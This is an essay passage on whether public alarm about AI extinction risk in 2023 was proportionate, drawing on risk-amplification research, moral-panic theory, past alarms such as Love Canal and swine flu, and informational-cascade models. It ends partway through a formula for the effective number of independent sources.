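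Bostrom thought a ban would be tragic because he believes humanity can't reach a really great future without machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Waiting also has dangers. If humanity develops advanced synthetic biology first, then molecular nanotechnology and then AI, it has to survive all three. If AI comes first and goes well, it could help to deal with the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that each technology carries a 10% risk of extinction. The total risk is about 27% if humanity faces all three in turn, but 10% if AI comes first and removes the other two risks. Even if hurrying doubled the risk from AI to 20%, AI first would still be safer. Bostrom added that the real comparison is more complicated, because people need time to prepare for AI.

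The interviewer, Florence Read, asked Bostrom whether he regretted his focus on risk. "Yeah," he answered. He said that for decades roughly 10,000 people had been building AI while about five thought about how to control it, but that the problem was now recognized and there was less need to add to the concern. Jordan Chase-Young, who admired the interview, wrote online that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk and now feared that a herd mentality would crush AI. Mowshowitz called this highly misleading, since Bostrom had spent most of the conversation on the dangers and still wanted more concern. Mowshowitz also admitted that he couldn't see why Bostrom should regret the focus, given Bostrom's other beliefs.

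Bostrom's "optimal level of concern" belongs to the last of the four baselines, the best level of attention or policy, because he judged concern by what it would lead the world to do, including whether it would ever build advanced AI. His remark that AI is more dangerous than most people have realised is about the size of the danger, and it implies that most people's credences were too low. The two views are consistent, since people can underestimate a risk and still support a policy that is too drastic. Citing him as evidence that the 2023 surge had overshot misreads him, because he thought concern was still slightly below the optimal level and was forecasting a possible overshoot.

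Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, agreed that never building advanced AI would be a catastrophe. But he thought underreaction was still much more likely than overreaction and would do much more harm. Mowshowitz suspected that Bensinger and Bostrom disagreed mainly about how much concern it takes to get the right precautions adopted. Bostrom thought it would take somewhat more concern than the world had, while Bensinger thought it would take much more, partly because he expected AI development to be very hard to stop. Mowshowitz added that the ideal level of concern is lower when governments choose their measures well, because they then need less alarm to push them into action.

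Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, doubted that society has "a single big dial labelled 'reaction'". He expected society to overreact and underreact at once, taking dramatic steps that achieve little while neglecting simple ones that would achieve more. If he is right, "too much concern" is a bad summary even for someone who has settled on a baseline, because a government could ban a harmless chatbot and leave the most dangerous research alone.

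### Whether a risk has a true level

Researchers who study public reactions to risk have argued since the 1980s over whether there is a right level of public concern. Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain why some risks that technical experts consider minor cause great alarm and economic damage. They proposed that information about a risk passes through "stations", including scientists, news media, activist groups and friends, and that each can strengthen or weaken the signal. The radiation released at Three Mile Island was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident brought stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. Signals can also weaken, and the public took relatively little interest in well-documented dangers such as smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

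Critics of the theory of social amplification of risk asked what was supposed to be amplified. *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012) reports that the sociologist Steve Rayner objected in 1988 that the idea implies a true level of risk, which is hard to accept where expertise is lacking or experts disagree. Arie Rip, another sociologist, asked the same year whether amplification should be counteracted at all. *It was like the Titanic*, a James Hutton Institute blog post, explains his question as whether people who call a risk amplified are describing a miscalculation or making a value judgement. The blogger agreed with Rip that the theory has no benchmark, and gave the example of his partner, a statistician who understands the probabilities of a plane crash better than he does but is the more nervous flyer. He couldn't say which of them had the wrong amount of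 worry.

Kasperson and colleagues had tried to answer this objection in advance. They deny that there is "true" and "distorted" risk, and they treat the public response as part of what determines how large a risk is. They also accept that amplification can correct experts, who tend to count deaths and injuries but leave out damage to the economy or to trust in institutions. This is a reasonable point about what to include in a risk, but it is hard to reconcile with the question they started from. To call a risk minor and the reaction to it strong, they needed a measure of the risk that was separate from the reaction. They used the assessments of technical experts, in effect adopting a baseline while denying that they had one.

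Busby and Onggo took the criticism further and treated amplification as something that groups accuse each other of. They drew on interviews and focus groups about outbreaks of animal diseases that can infect people. Participants included farmers, vets, virologists, officials and mothers of young children. Each group trusted its own view and found reasons why the others exaggerated or played down the danger. Some people thought the media sensationalised bird flu, while virologists tended to think that journalists underplayed it out of scientific ignorance. Members of the public did not use official statements to correct their first impressions. One group blamed the reassuring official advice about a 2007 outbreak on a conspiracy between government and industry. Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, noted that people readily used clichés such as "crying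 wolf" and "scare-mongering". People used the words "panic" and "complacency" in a similar way in the arguments of 2023.

*Risk, flora and fauna*, a later conference paper on the same research, draws the strongest conclusion. It argues that differences over the size of a risk are not simply distortions of a known value, and that quantitative tools should not "trump" the social process of arguing about it. Applied to AI, this would mean that we can report who accused whom of what during the 2023 surge, but not whether the surge overshot.

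Disagreement about a risk makes a baseline hard to establish, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. The critics are right that calling a reaction amplified presupposes a benchmark, and that an expert assessment isn't the truth. But they need a benchmark themselves whenever they say that experts can be mistaken. The James Hutton Institute's blogger notes a consensus, after the Grenfell Tower fire in London, that the risk had gone "under the radar". If it had, people before the fire were less concerned than they should have been, even though they still disagreed about the risk.

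### Proportion in moral panics

Andreessen called the mood of 2023 a moral panic, and the same dispute runs through research on moral panics. Cohen (1972) made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a study of the outcry over two British youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. In his introduction to the third edition, Cohen stressed that calling something a moral panic does not imply that the problem is imaginary. The label suggests that people have exaggerated the problem, compared with either more reliable information about it or other, more serious problems. These tests can give different results, since people could fear AI more than the evidence about it warrants and still fear it too little compared with how much they fear some lesser danger.

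Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, whose 1994 book became the standard text, listed five features of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, consensus, disproportion and volatility (Garland, 2008, *On the concept of moral panic*). Disproportion is the feature that makes the label a criticism, and it is the hardest to establish. Consensus was also doubtful in 2023, since prominent people disputed the extinction warnings from the start.

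The criminologist P. A. J. Waddington attacked the idea of disproportion in an influential paper, *Mugging as a moral panic* (1986). Stuart Hall and colleagues had described the alarm over street robbery in 1970s Britain as a moral panic, partly because crime figures had not worsened dramatically. Waddington replied that they had confused rates of change with increments of change. If robberies go from 1,000 to 1,500 and then to 2,100 (invented figures), the growth rate falls from 50% to 40% while the annual increase rises from 500 to 600. The same figures can therefore be described as a slowdown or a worsening. Changes in credence can likewise be described either way, depending on whether they are measured in percentage points or log-odds. Waddington also objected more broadly that Hall and colleagues had no criterion of proportion, and so could not tell a panic from a sober appraisal.

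Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, defended the concept and pointed out that some of its critics contradicted themselves. They claimed that nobody can measure concern against a threat, but also that concern about LSD in the 1960s was in proportion to the threat. If the two can't be compared, Goode replied, nobody can call the concern proportionate either. The same objection applies to anyone who says it is meaningless to call concern excessive and then insists that the alarm over AI was about right.

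Goode's clues for recognising disproportion include false stories of harm, rare bad outcomes presented as typical, and extreme language. In the LSD case, a 1967 research report that the drug damaged chromosomes got enormous publicity, while a careful refutation in 1971 got much less. These clues are useful for judging claims that AI has already caused some harm. They are weaker for claims about human extinction, which has no past cases to misreport. Extreme language is also a poor clue here, because someone warning of extinction on good evidence would have to use it too.

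Garland thinks researchers can often find solid ground on matters of fact, such as the size of a risk, but that moral judgements about how people should respond will continue to differ. For AI, that makes the predictions about extinction, misuse and capabilities easier to assess, at least in principle, than the recommendation to treat the risk as a global priority. Garland gives Philip Jenkins as an example of someone who changed his mind after assessing the facts. Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that social menaces were overblown, and he set out to write a book debunking the alarm about child pornography on the internet. After looking into how much of it there was, he ended up trying to raise public concern.

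## Using past alarms as a starting estimate

Jenkins set out to debunk an alarm and ended up joining it, but one reversal is weak evidence. If most past alarms that spread as cascades proved baseless, then a person who heard in 2023 that concern about AI was a cascade had a reason to doubt the danger before looking at any evidence about AI.

Using past alarms as a starting estimate means reasoning from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. Forecasters call the set of similar cases a reference class. For example, a doctor who knows that 2% of patients with a certain kind of headache have a tumour starts at 2%, then raises or lowers the figure after seeing the scan. Past alarms could give a starting estimate for AI if we can tell which of them were baseless, but that is hard even for alarms that scientists have studied for decades.

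### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with soil and sold the site to the local school board for a dollar, and a school and more than 200 houses were built there. In 1978, after heavy rain made the canal overflow and newspapers reported residents' fears, a housewife named Lois Gibbs organised her neighbours to protest. The state declared a health emergency that August and agreed to move 239 families. In May 1980 a leaked study, which scientists later discredited, reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families that month. Congress then passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites across the country, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

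Love Canal is the longest example in Kuran and Sunstein's 1999 article on availability cascades. They judged it still unproven that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", had ever posed a significant risk to anyone. They mentioned follow-up studies that had found no abnormal health trends among the residents. But their source for those studies was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, whose compilers had already decided that the Love Canal scare was unfounded.

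By then, New York State's health department had begun a much larger follow-up of people it had interviewed between 1978 and 1982. Its researchers divided the number of deaths or illnesses in this group by the number expected at the rates for other New Yorkers of the same age and sex living outside New York City. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.39 means 39% more than expected. The 95% interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, so if it includes 1, there may have been no difference.

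| Outcome, 1979–1996 | Ratio to New York State | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| Death from cancer | 0.94 | 0.81–1.08 |
| Death from a heart attack | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Death from injury or poisoning | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |
| Suicide (part of the row above) | 1.70 | 0.99–2.72 |
| New cancer of any type | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| New bladder cancer | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
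| New kidney cancer | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

The figures for deaths come from *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008), a study of 6,181 people, of whom 725 died. When the researchers compared the residents with the rest of Niagara County instead of the state, the excess of heart attacks disappeared (1.00 for men and 1.04 for women), so it may have been regional. The excess of deaths from injury remained and was largest among women, at 1.95 times the state's rate (1.25–2.90). The researchers could not rule out that chemicals had affected residents' nerves or hearts, but they also suggested that years of stress might have led to drinking, accidents and suicide. If stress was the cause, the alarm, rather than the waste, may have caused some of these deaths. The excess could also be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons.

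*Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) reports 304 cancers among 5,052 people. The 23 bladder cancers and 12 kidney cancers were too few to distinguish a real excess from chance. Among the adults who had given full interviews, those exposed as children had 17 times the rate of these two cancers, but that result is based on only two patients, and its interval runs from 3 to 99.

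The finding of "no difference" does not rule out harm. About 700 residents would have died at the state's rates, so the top of the interval for all causes, 1.12, would mean more than 80 extra deaths. The researchers had no data on anyone who died before 1978, and half of the group were still under 50 when the study ended. Clapp (2009) wrote in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* that the full account of the health effects was yet to come.

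The clearest sign of harm came two years later. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) covered 1,799 children born to 980 women from the area. Babies born at Love Canal before the relocation were significantly more likely to be premature than babies elsewhere in the state. Birth defects were also more common than expected among boys born from 1983 to 1996, though chance could explain that. Blood samples from the time of the crisis also showed higher levels of two chlorobenzenes, a type of chemical Hooker had buried in the canal, in people living nearest to it than in people farther away.

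Kuran and Sunstein's "assuming it occurred" is therefore harder to defend now. Their conclusion that nobody had proved a significant risk still holds for deaths and for cancer as a whole. It is weaker for newborn babies, although a raised rate of premature birth doesn't prove that the chemicals caused it. The most frightening reports of 1979 and 1980, of chromosome damage and very high miscarriage rates, remain discredited. Anyone sorting past alarms into sound and baseless could therefore classify Love Canal as either.

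### The coronavirus in early 2020

Sunstein later judged an alarm while it was happening. In a February 2020 Bloomberg Opinion column, he wrote that nobody could yet specify the size of the coronavirus threat, but that a lot of people were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He blamed probability neglect, the tendency to think about how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is.

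His evidence for this tendency was an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich. They asked one group how much they would pay to avoid a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and another group how much they would pay to avoid a 99% chance. The median answers were $7 and $10. For a less frightening threat, losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18.

The column claimed that most people in North America and Europe did not need to worry much about catching the disease at the time. It also predicted that unless the disease was contained soon, it would cause much more fear and disruption than the actual risk warranted.

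The claim may well have been right, but it was compatible with great danger later. Suppose one person in a million has a disease and the number of cases doubles every three days. Nobody runs much risk this week, but after 30 days one person in 1,000 has it, and after 45 days about one in 30. So someone could be frightened in February of what April might bring and still judge February's risk correctly.

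The forecast did worse, judging by what Sunstein himself wrote later. On 26 March 2020, in *This Time the Numbers Show We Can't Be Too Careful*, he defended expensive precautions and called it reckless to go back to normal by Easter. He cited one estimate that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths in seven months, and another that stricter measures would bring net benefits of about $5 trillion. These were projections, and a costly public policy can be worthwhile even when people exaggerate their own risk. But in February Sunstein had expected people to cancel holidays and refuse to fly without adequate reason, and a month later he endorsed closing much of public life.

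Sunstein had some excuse, since better estimates had appeared in the meantime. But he was wrong to infer an overestimate from a bias. Probability neglect makes fear insensitive to probability. In the experiment, people would pay almost as much to avoid a 1% chance as a 99% chance. Such fear is too strong when the probability is low and may be too weak when it is high. We need to know the probability to tell which error people are making, and Sunstein had said that nobody knew the size of the threat. Similarly, a critic who observes that human extinction is a gripping idea may have explained why people would ignore its probability, but she hasn't shown that the probability is low.

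Sieroń (2020), in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?*, argued that Sunstein's use of the concept was unjustified. He proposed that people who played down the epidemic might have exponential-growth bias, underestimating how quickly something that keeps doubling becomes large. He also doubted that probability theory applies easily to pandemics, where the environment is uncertain and averages over many cases may not describe what happens to one society over time. His first objection is more useful here because it identifies an equally credible bias with the opposite effect, and both biases could be at work in different people. Shimizu, Yoshimura and Hato (2022), in *Can probability neglect bias promote social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic?*, suggested that probability neglect may have done some good, since a stay-at-home order works only if people change their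 behaviour quickly.

### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Two famous cases are too few to give a base rate. The most ambitious attempt at a count is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm before the science is certain. Critics often object that this leads to a stream of needless regulation. To test that objection, the researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts for alarms that somebody had called false, and found 88. Hansen and Tickner later presented the results for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

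An alarm had to pass two tests to count as a "regulatory false positive". Regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which they put at 67–95%, that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 passed. Hansen and Tickner listed their verdict on every case, which gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Why a case belongs there | Example |
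|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics had looked at only some of the possible harms | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
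| False positive | 4 | Both tests met | Swine flu in 1976 |

The tests suit a study of regulation, but they leave out some of the alarms that matter most to a study of belief. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) and autism, many British parents stopped vaccinating their children. Large studies found no link. This is one of the clearest cases of a mistaken belief spreading widely, but it doesn't count as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The requirement of high confidence also excludes any alarm that scientists haven't yet refuted, and proving that something is harmless is often very hard.

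In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of counting but thought the researchers had been far too quick to call a risk real. He said they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values, or took a reported association between an exposure and a disease as proof that one caused the other. Under such criteria, even a nonexistent risk can count as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also suggest that the list of accusations is long because some industries have recruited experts to deny risks whether or not the risks are real.

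The dispute is partly about what "unfounded" means. The American Council on Science and Health, which supplied many of the 88 cases, included scares in which somebody had exaggerated a very small risk, such as the one over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in every 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. The US Environmental Protection Agency eventually put the figure at one in 250,000, about sixty times lower, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Kuran and Sunstein present the episode as a costly error, whereas Hansen and Tickner file it under risk-risk trade-offs and class Love Canal as a real risk. Neither list records how much each alarm overstated the danger, and we would need to know that to judge whether a credence of 10% should have been 5%.

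With so much depending on definitions, the same 88 cases can yield very different rates of false alarm:

- Hansen and Tickner's own count is 4 out of 88, or 5%.
- Counting only the real risks and the false positives gives 4 out of 32, or 12.5%.
- Adding the 11 unregulated alarms, and assuming they were all false, gives 15 out of 43, or 35%.
- Treating every alarm as false unless it is listed as a real risk gives 60 out of 88, or 68%.

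Even the number 88 is uncertain, because some related cases are listed separately. Love Canal and the Superfund waste sites are separate entries, although Love Canal led to the Superfund law. Second-hand smoke appears three times, for lung cancer, breast cancer and hearing problems.

### Swine flu in 1976

The swine flu programme is the best documented of the four overreactions; the others concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme that December, after reports of 107 cases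 of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was affecting roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

The decision shows some signs of a cascade. The experts whom Ford consulted voted unanimously to go ahead, though many felt that he had already decided. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the committee never properly discussed this. Officials also carried on despite knowing that a British team had injected six volunteers with the virus and only four had developed symptoms, all minor.

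Still, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what people knew, and arithmetic supports them. If the vaccine gave one person in 100,000 the nerve disease, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would cause 2,000 cases and, at the death rate among the reported cases, about 110 deaths. The 1957 epidemic had killed about 70,000 people. Counting only deaths and assuming the vaccine worked perfectly, the programme was worth starting if the chance of an epidemic as deadly as the one in 1957 was greater than about one in 600. Stockpiling might have been better still. But the lack of an epidemic doesn't show that Ford's advisers were unjustified in fearing one.

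### How the choice of cases sets the rate

Kuran and Sunstein say in a footnote that they chose their examples to illustrate regulation driven by cascades instead of sound evidence. That is a reasonable way to explain a mechanism, and they add that their argument doesn't depend on the particular cases. But nobody can use these examples to estimate how often cascades go wrong, because Kuran and Sunstein chose cases that had gone wrong.

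Hansen and colleagues' list has a different bias, because it includes only alarms that someone had called false. Suppose 300 of 1,000 alarms were baseless, and critics wrote about 80% of the baseless ones and 10% of the sound ones. Their books would describe 240 baseless alarms and 70 sound ones. Someone who knew only those books would think 77% of alarms were baseless, when the true figure was 30%. Selection can also produce the opposite bias. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies about early warnings that governments had wrongly ignored, and someone who read only that volume would conclude that alarms are always right.

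A better list would include cases regardless of how they turned out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur came closer to this. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified, and judged them with the benefit of another generation's knowledge. Mazur found that warnings from scientists working in a conventional way at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as warnings from officials or citizen advocates. The 2023 warnings are hard to place in these categories because Hinton and Bengio are eminent scientists, but signing a one-sentence statement is not the conventional way to report a scientific result.

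Even an unbiased list of cascades would need a comparison group. Suppose 40 alarms spread as cascades and 16 of them, or 40%, proved baseless. If 60 other alarms spread in some other way and 24 of those, also 40%, proved baseless, then knowing that an alarm spread as a cascade would not help us judge whether it was sound. Neither Kuran and Sunstein nor Hansen and colleagues made this comparison, so their cases cannot show that cascades make error more likely.

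### What carries over to AI

The past alarms mostly concerned a substance or disease that already existed. Researchers could measure the chemicals in a basement and count the premature babies. The main fear of 2023 was about AI systems that nobody had built yet, so researchers could not study their harm in the same way.

The problem is worse for human extinction, because people can only look back on past warnings of it if none of them came true. Many of the warnings about AI were also statements of probability. If twenty people each warn of a different disaster and each correctly gives it a 5% chance, we should expect nineteen of the disasters not to happen, so counting those nineteen as false alarms would treat correct estimates as mistakes.

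Past alarms therefore don't supply a starting estimate for the probability of extinction by 2100. They provide a little evidence on the cruder question of whether there was any real danger behind the 2023 surge. But rates on a single list range from 5% to 68%, which is too wide to support a confident answer, so it would be a mistake to start by assuming that the alarm was either baseless or sound. The example of Love Canal gives the civil servant with a credence of 10% no reason to change it.

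A more modest lesson from past alarms is that it makes sense to check a startling report before relying on it. The chromosome study at Love Canal and the first cancer estimate for Alar both frightened people far more than later evidence justified. These cases come from a list of errors, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. Still, a reader in 2023 could sensibly have been cautious about a viral story of a chatbot's sinister behaviour. Doubting the danger as a whole would have required evidence about the danger itself, as it did for Sunstein in February 2020.

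## How much weight the agreement of others can carry

Readers in 2023 could not get a usable starting estimate from past alarms, and few could examine GPT-4 closely enough to form their own, so most had to rely on what other people thought. By the end of May, more than 350 researchers, executives and public figures had signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. How much their agreement counted as evidence depended on how many had reached their views independently rather than by following someone else, such as Hinton.

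### Two opinions and a thousand followers

The urn game is a version of the standard model of an informational cascade, from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Suppose that instead of guessing an urn, people decide in turn whether to endorse a warning that is initially equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability p, say 0.7. They endorse the warning if it seems more likely sound than unsound, and toss a coin if the two seem equally likely.

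Ada goes first. She has only her own signal, so she endorses the warning if her signal supports it, and everyone can infer her signal from her choice.

Ben sees Ada endorse a claim. If his own signal is also favourable, he endorses it too. If his signal is unfavourable, it cancels out Ada's and he tosses a coin. His endorsement is weaker evidence than Ada's because it may have come from the coin toss.

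Cleo sees two endorsements. She knows that Ada's signal was favourable and that Ben's probably was, which outweighs a single unfavourable signal of her own. Like the third player in the urn game, she endorses regardless of her own signal, and so does everyone after her. If Ada and Ben had disagreed, Cleo would have known that their signals cancelled out and decided as if she were first.

Now suppose the warning is sound. Ada and Ben both get favourable signals with probability p², or 0.49. Ada gets a favourable signal, Ben an unfavourable one and the coin makes him endorse with probability p(1 − p)/2, or 0.105. A correct cascade therefore starts with this pair with probability 0.595. The same reasoning gives 0.195 for a wrong cascade, in which both reject the warning. In the remaining 0.21 they disagree, and the next pair faces the same chances again. The probability that the cascade, when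 it comes, is correct is therefore 0.595 divided by 0.79, or in general:

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

In the basic cascade model, each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees the choices of those who went before but not their signals. Someone who follows a large crowd is right about 63% of the time when p is 0.6, 75% when it is 0.7 and 94% when it is 0.9, which is only three to five percentage points better than relying on their own signal. If people could see one another's signals, a large crowd would almost certainly get it right. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of this research, calculate that people in this model who see only choices always get less than half of that possible improvement.

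Nearly everyone in the crowd adds no evidence. With p at 0.7, Ada's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. Ben's has a ratio of 1.3 once we know about Ada's, which makes about 3 for the pair. Cleo would have endorsed the warning whatever her own evidence was, so her endorsement has a ratio of exactly 1, and so does the thousandth follower's. The table shows how these endorsements would change the credence of an onlooker who starts at 2%.

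| Endorsements seen, with no rejections | Justified credence if they form a cascade | Justified credence if each reports an independent signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 6% | 10% |
| 5 | 6% | 59% |
| 10 | 6% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6% | practically 100% |

An onlooker who mistakes ten people in a cascade for ten independent judges would end up at 99% when the evidence supports 6%. The table illustrates this double counting but does not estimate AI risk, because the model assumes that the people in the cascade start from even odds. If they too started at 2%, and endorsed only warnings they thought more likely true than false, Ada would stay silent even after a favourable signal, since it would raise her credence to only 4.5%. Everyone after her would stay silent too. The figures still apply if people endorse a warning as soon as their credence rises above its starting point, but nobody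 knows what threshold the real signatories used.

If everyone keeps quiet whatever they themselves have seen, that is also a cascade. Some of the silence about AI risk before 2023 may have been a cascade of this kind.

### Why cascades break easily

A follower who understands her situation knows that the crowd's opinion rests on about two signals. If each signal is right 70% of the time, she should be 88% confident that the crowd is right if her own signal agrees and 57% confident if it doesn't. A rational cascade can justify moderate confidence at most. Eyster and Rabin (2010) point out that if rational people settle on a belief with 99% confidence, they are right 99% of the time, so a rational cascade can't explain why a society is often certain of something false.

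For the same reason, a little news can overturn a cascade. Suppose that after a thousand endorsements somebody publishes a single unfavourable signal, no more reliable than anyone else's. The odds that the warning is sound fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. The next person with an unfavourable signal then finds the odds against the warning and rejects it. "A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades" (1992) contrasts this with conformity that people enforce by punishing dissenters, which becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. A belief that survives much contrary news therefore probably rests on something else, such as social pressure or better evidence.

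Even a suspicion that the facts have changed can be enough to end a cascade. In one version of the model, there is a 10% chance that the correct answer is redrawn at random just before the 101st person decides, and so a 5% chance that it is different. That person goes back to relying on her own signal, and the probability that the crowd ends up switching sides is over 9%. GPT-4 gave people good reason to suspect that something had changed. If many researchers had been dismissing AI risk because their colleagues did, its release could have led them to think for themselves. A sudden shift in opinion would then have been the end of one cascade and possibly the start of another.

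Who speaks first matters too. If Ada goes first and her signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Ben and everyone after him will follow her even against their own signals. The whole crowd is then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when Ada's signal is no better than the others'. Bikhchandani and colleagues call someone in Ada's position a fashion leader. They mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, as some courts still do, which keeps junior judges from deferring to senior ones. The May statement did roughly the opposite, since Hinton had announced his fears four weeks earlier and his name and Bengio's headed the published list.

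A signature is also a crude way to report an opinion. Cascades form in the model because people have only two options, so a small difference in evidence usually doesn't change their choice. If each person announced her exact credence, the number would reflect any signal she had, and in most versions of the model no cascade would form. A researcher who writes "4%, up from 1%" tells others much more than one who signs a sentence about global priorities.

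### How real people follow

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid people to play the urn game, and rational cascades formed in most of the rounds where they could. Other laboratories got less clear results. In *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005) repeated the experiment with 227 people and concluded that fewer than one in ten could make the deductions the model requires.

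*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) pooled 13 such experiments and found that people follow others too little. When a player would have done best to go against her own signal, she usually stuck with it. The average player gave up her signal only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, though any odds above even should have been enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker calculated that players in these situations earned 53% of what they could have, barely more than they would have earned by guessing.

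Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) replied that Weizsäcker had judged the players too harshly. Weizsäcker had used the draws that happened to occur to estimate how reliable the signals were, although the experimenters had told the players the true figures. Their reanalysis used the true figures and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. It found that players followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and earned 87% of the possible payoff. But it confirmed that players relied too much on their own signals, and the odds against a signal had to reach roughly 1.6 to 1 before half of them would abandon it.

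By either estimate, Cleo would often break the cascade. Her odds in favour of following Ada and Ben against her own signal are only 1.3 to 1, and most people in these experiments would have gone their own way. That would be a mistake for her, but it would help everyone after her. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, proved that a few such people can correct a wrong cascade, even if nobody knows who they are. By their formula, if two thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour, about 150 of the first 1,000 players would need to rely on their own ball, and fewer than 400 of the first million. So a large group of real people probably carries more information than the two signals it carries in the model. How much more is hard to say, because people reading about AI, unlike players in a laboratory, don't know exactly how good their own signal is.

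The onlookers make a different mistake, which Eyster and Rabin modelled. They treat each person's choice as a report of that person's own evidence, forgetting that the others were also watching. If 100 people walk into the same restaurant one by one, a naive observer counts 100 signals in its favour, when a rational observer would count about two. The mistake persists even if everyone announces their exact credence. The third person counts the first person's signal twice, once directly and once through the second person. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. If the early signals are misleading, no amount of later evidence is guaranteed to correct them. In the main simulation, the group became completely confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time.

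Eyster and Rabin meant this as an extreme case, but experiments suggest that many people do count this way. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 American adults read invented news articles about the Japanese economy and rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. A second group read four optimistic articles, each quoting a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Its ratings were 15 points higher than the first group's. A third group read the same set, except that all four optimistic articles quoted the same expert. Its ratings were 13 points higher than the first group's, although most of its members could correctly say afterwards whom the articles had quoted.

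Readers may have assumed that four journalists would not all rely on a bad expert, so Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays by students, who had no way to check their sources. The gap between one expert and four was a single point. Asking people to name the sources before rating made little difference either. With 80 people in each group, a real gap of several points could have gone undetected, but readers clearly did not treat one expert quoted four times as one expert.

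In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed 132 people up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. Confidence rose at first whether the posts cited the same expert or different ones. After about four posts, it levelled off for people who kept seeing the same expert but continued to rise for those who saw new ones. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had a similar result. People can evidently tell a repeated source from a new one when they are shown the repetition. Readers in 2023 had much less help, because newspapers that reported a new signatory seldom reported whose arguments had persuaded her.

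### How many opinions 350 signatures are worth

Statisticians have a formula for discounting opinions that partly depend on one another. Suppose n people each give an estimate, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors: 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if the two always make the same mistake. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of v/n, where v is the variance of one person's estimate. Correlation raises this to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets the second expression equal to the variance of a smaller group of independent people and solves for the size of that group, which is the effective number of sources:

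n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

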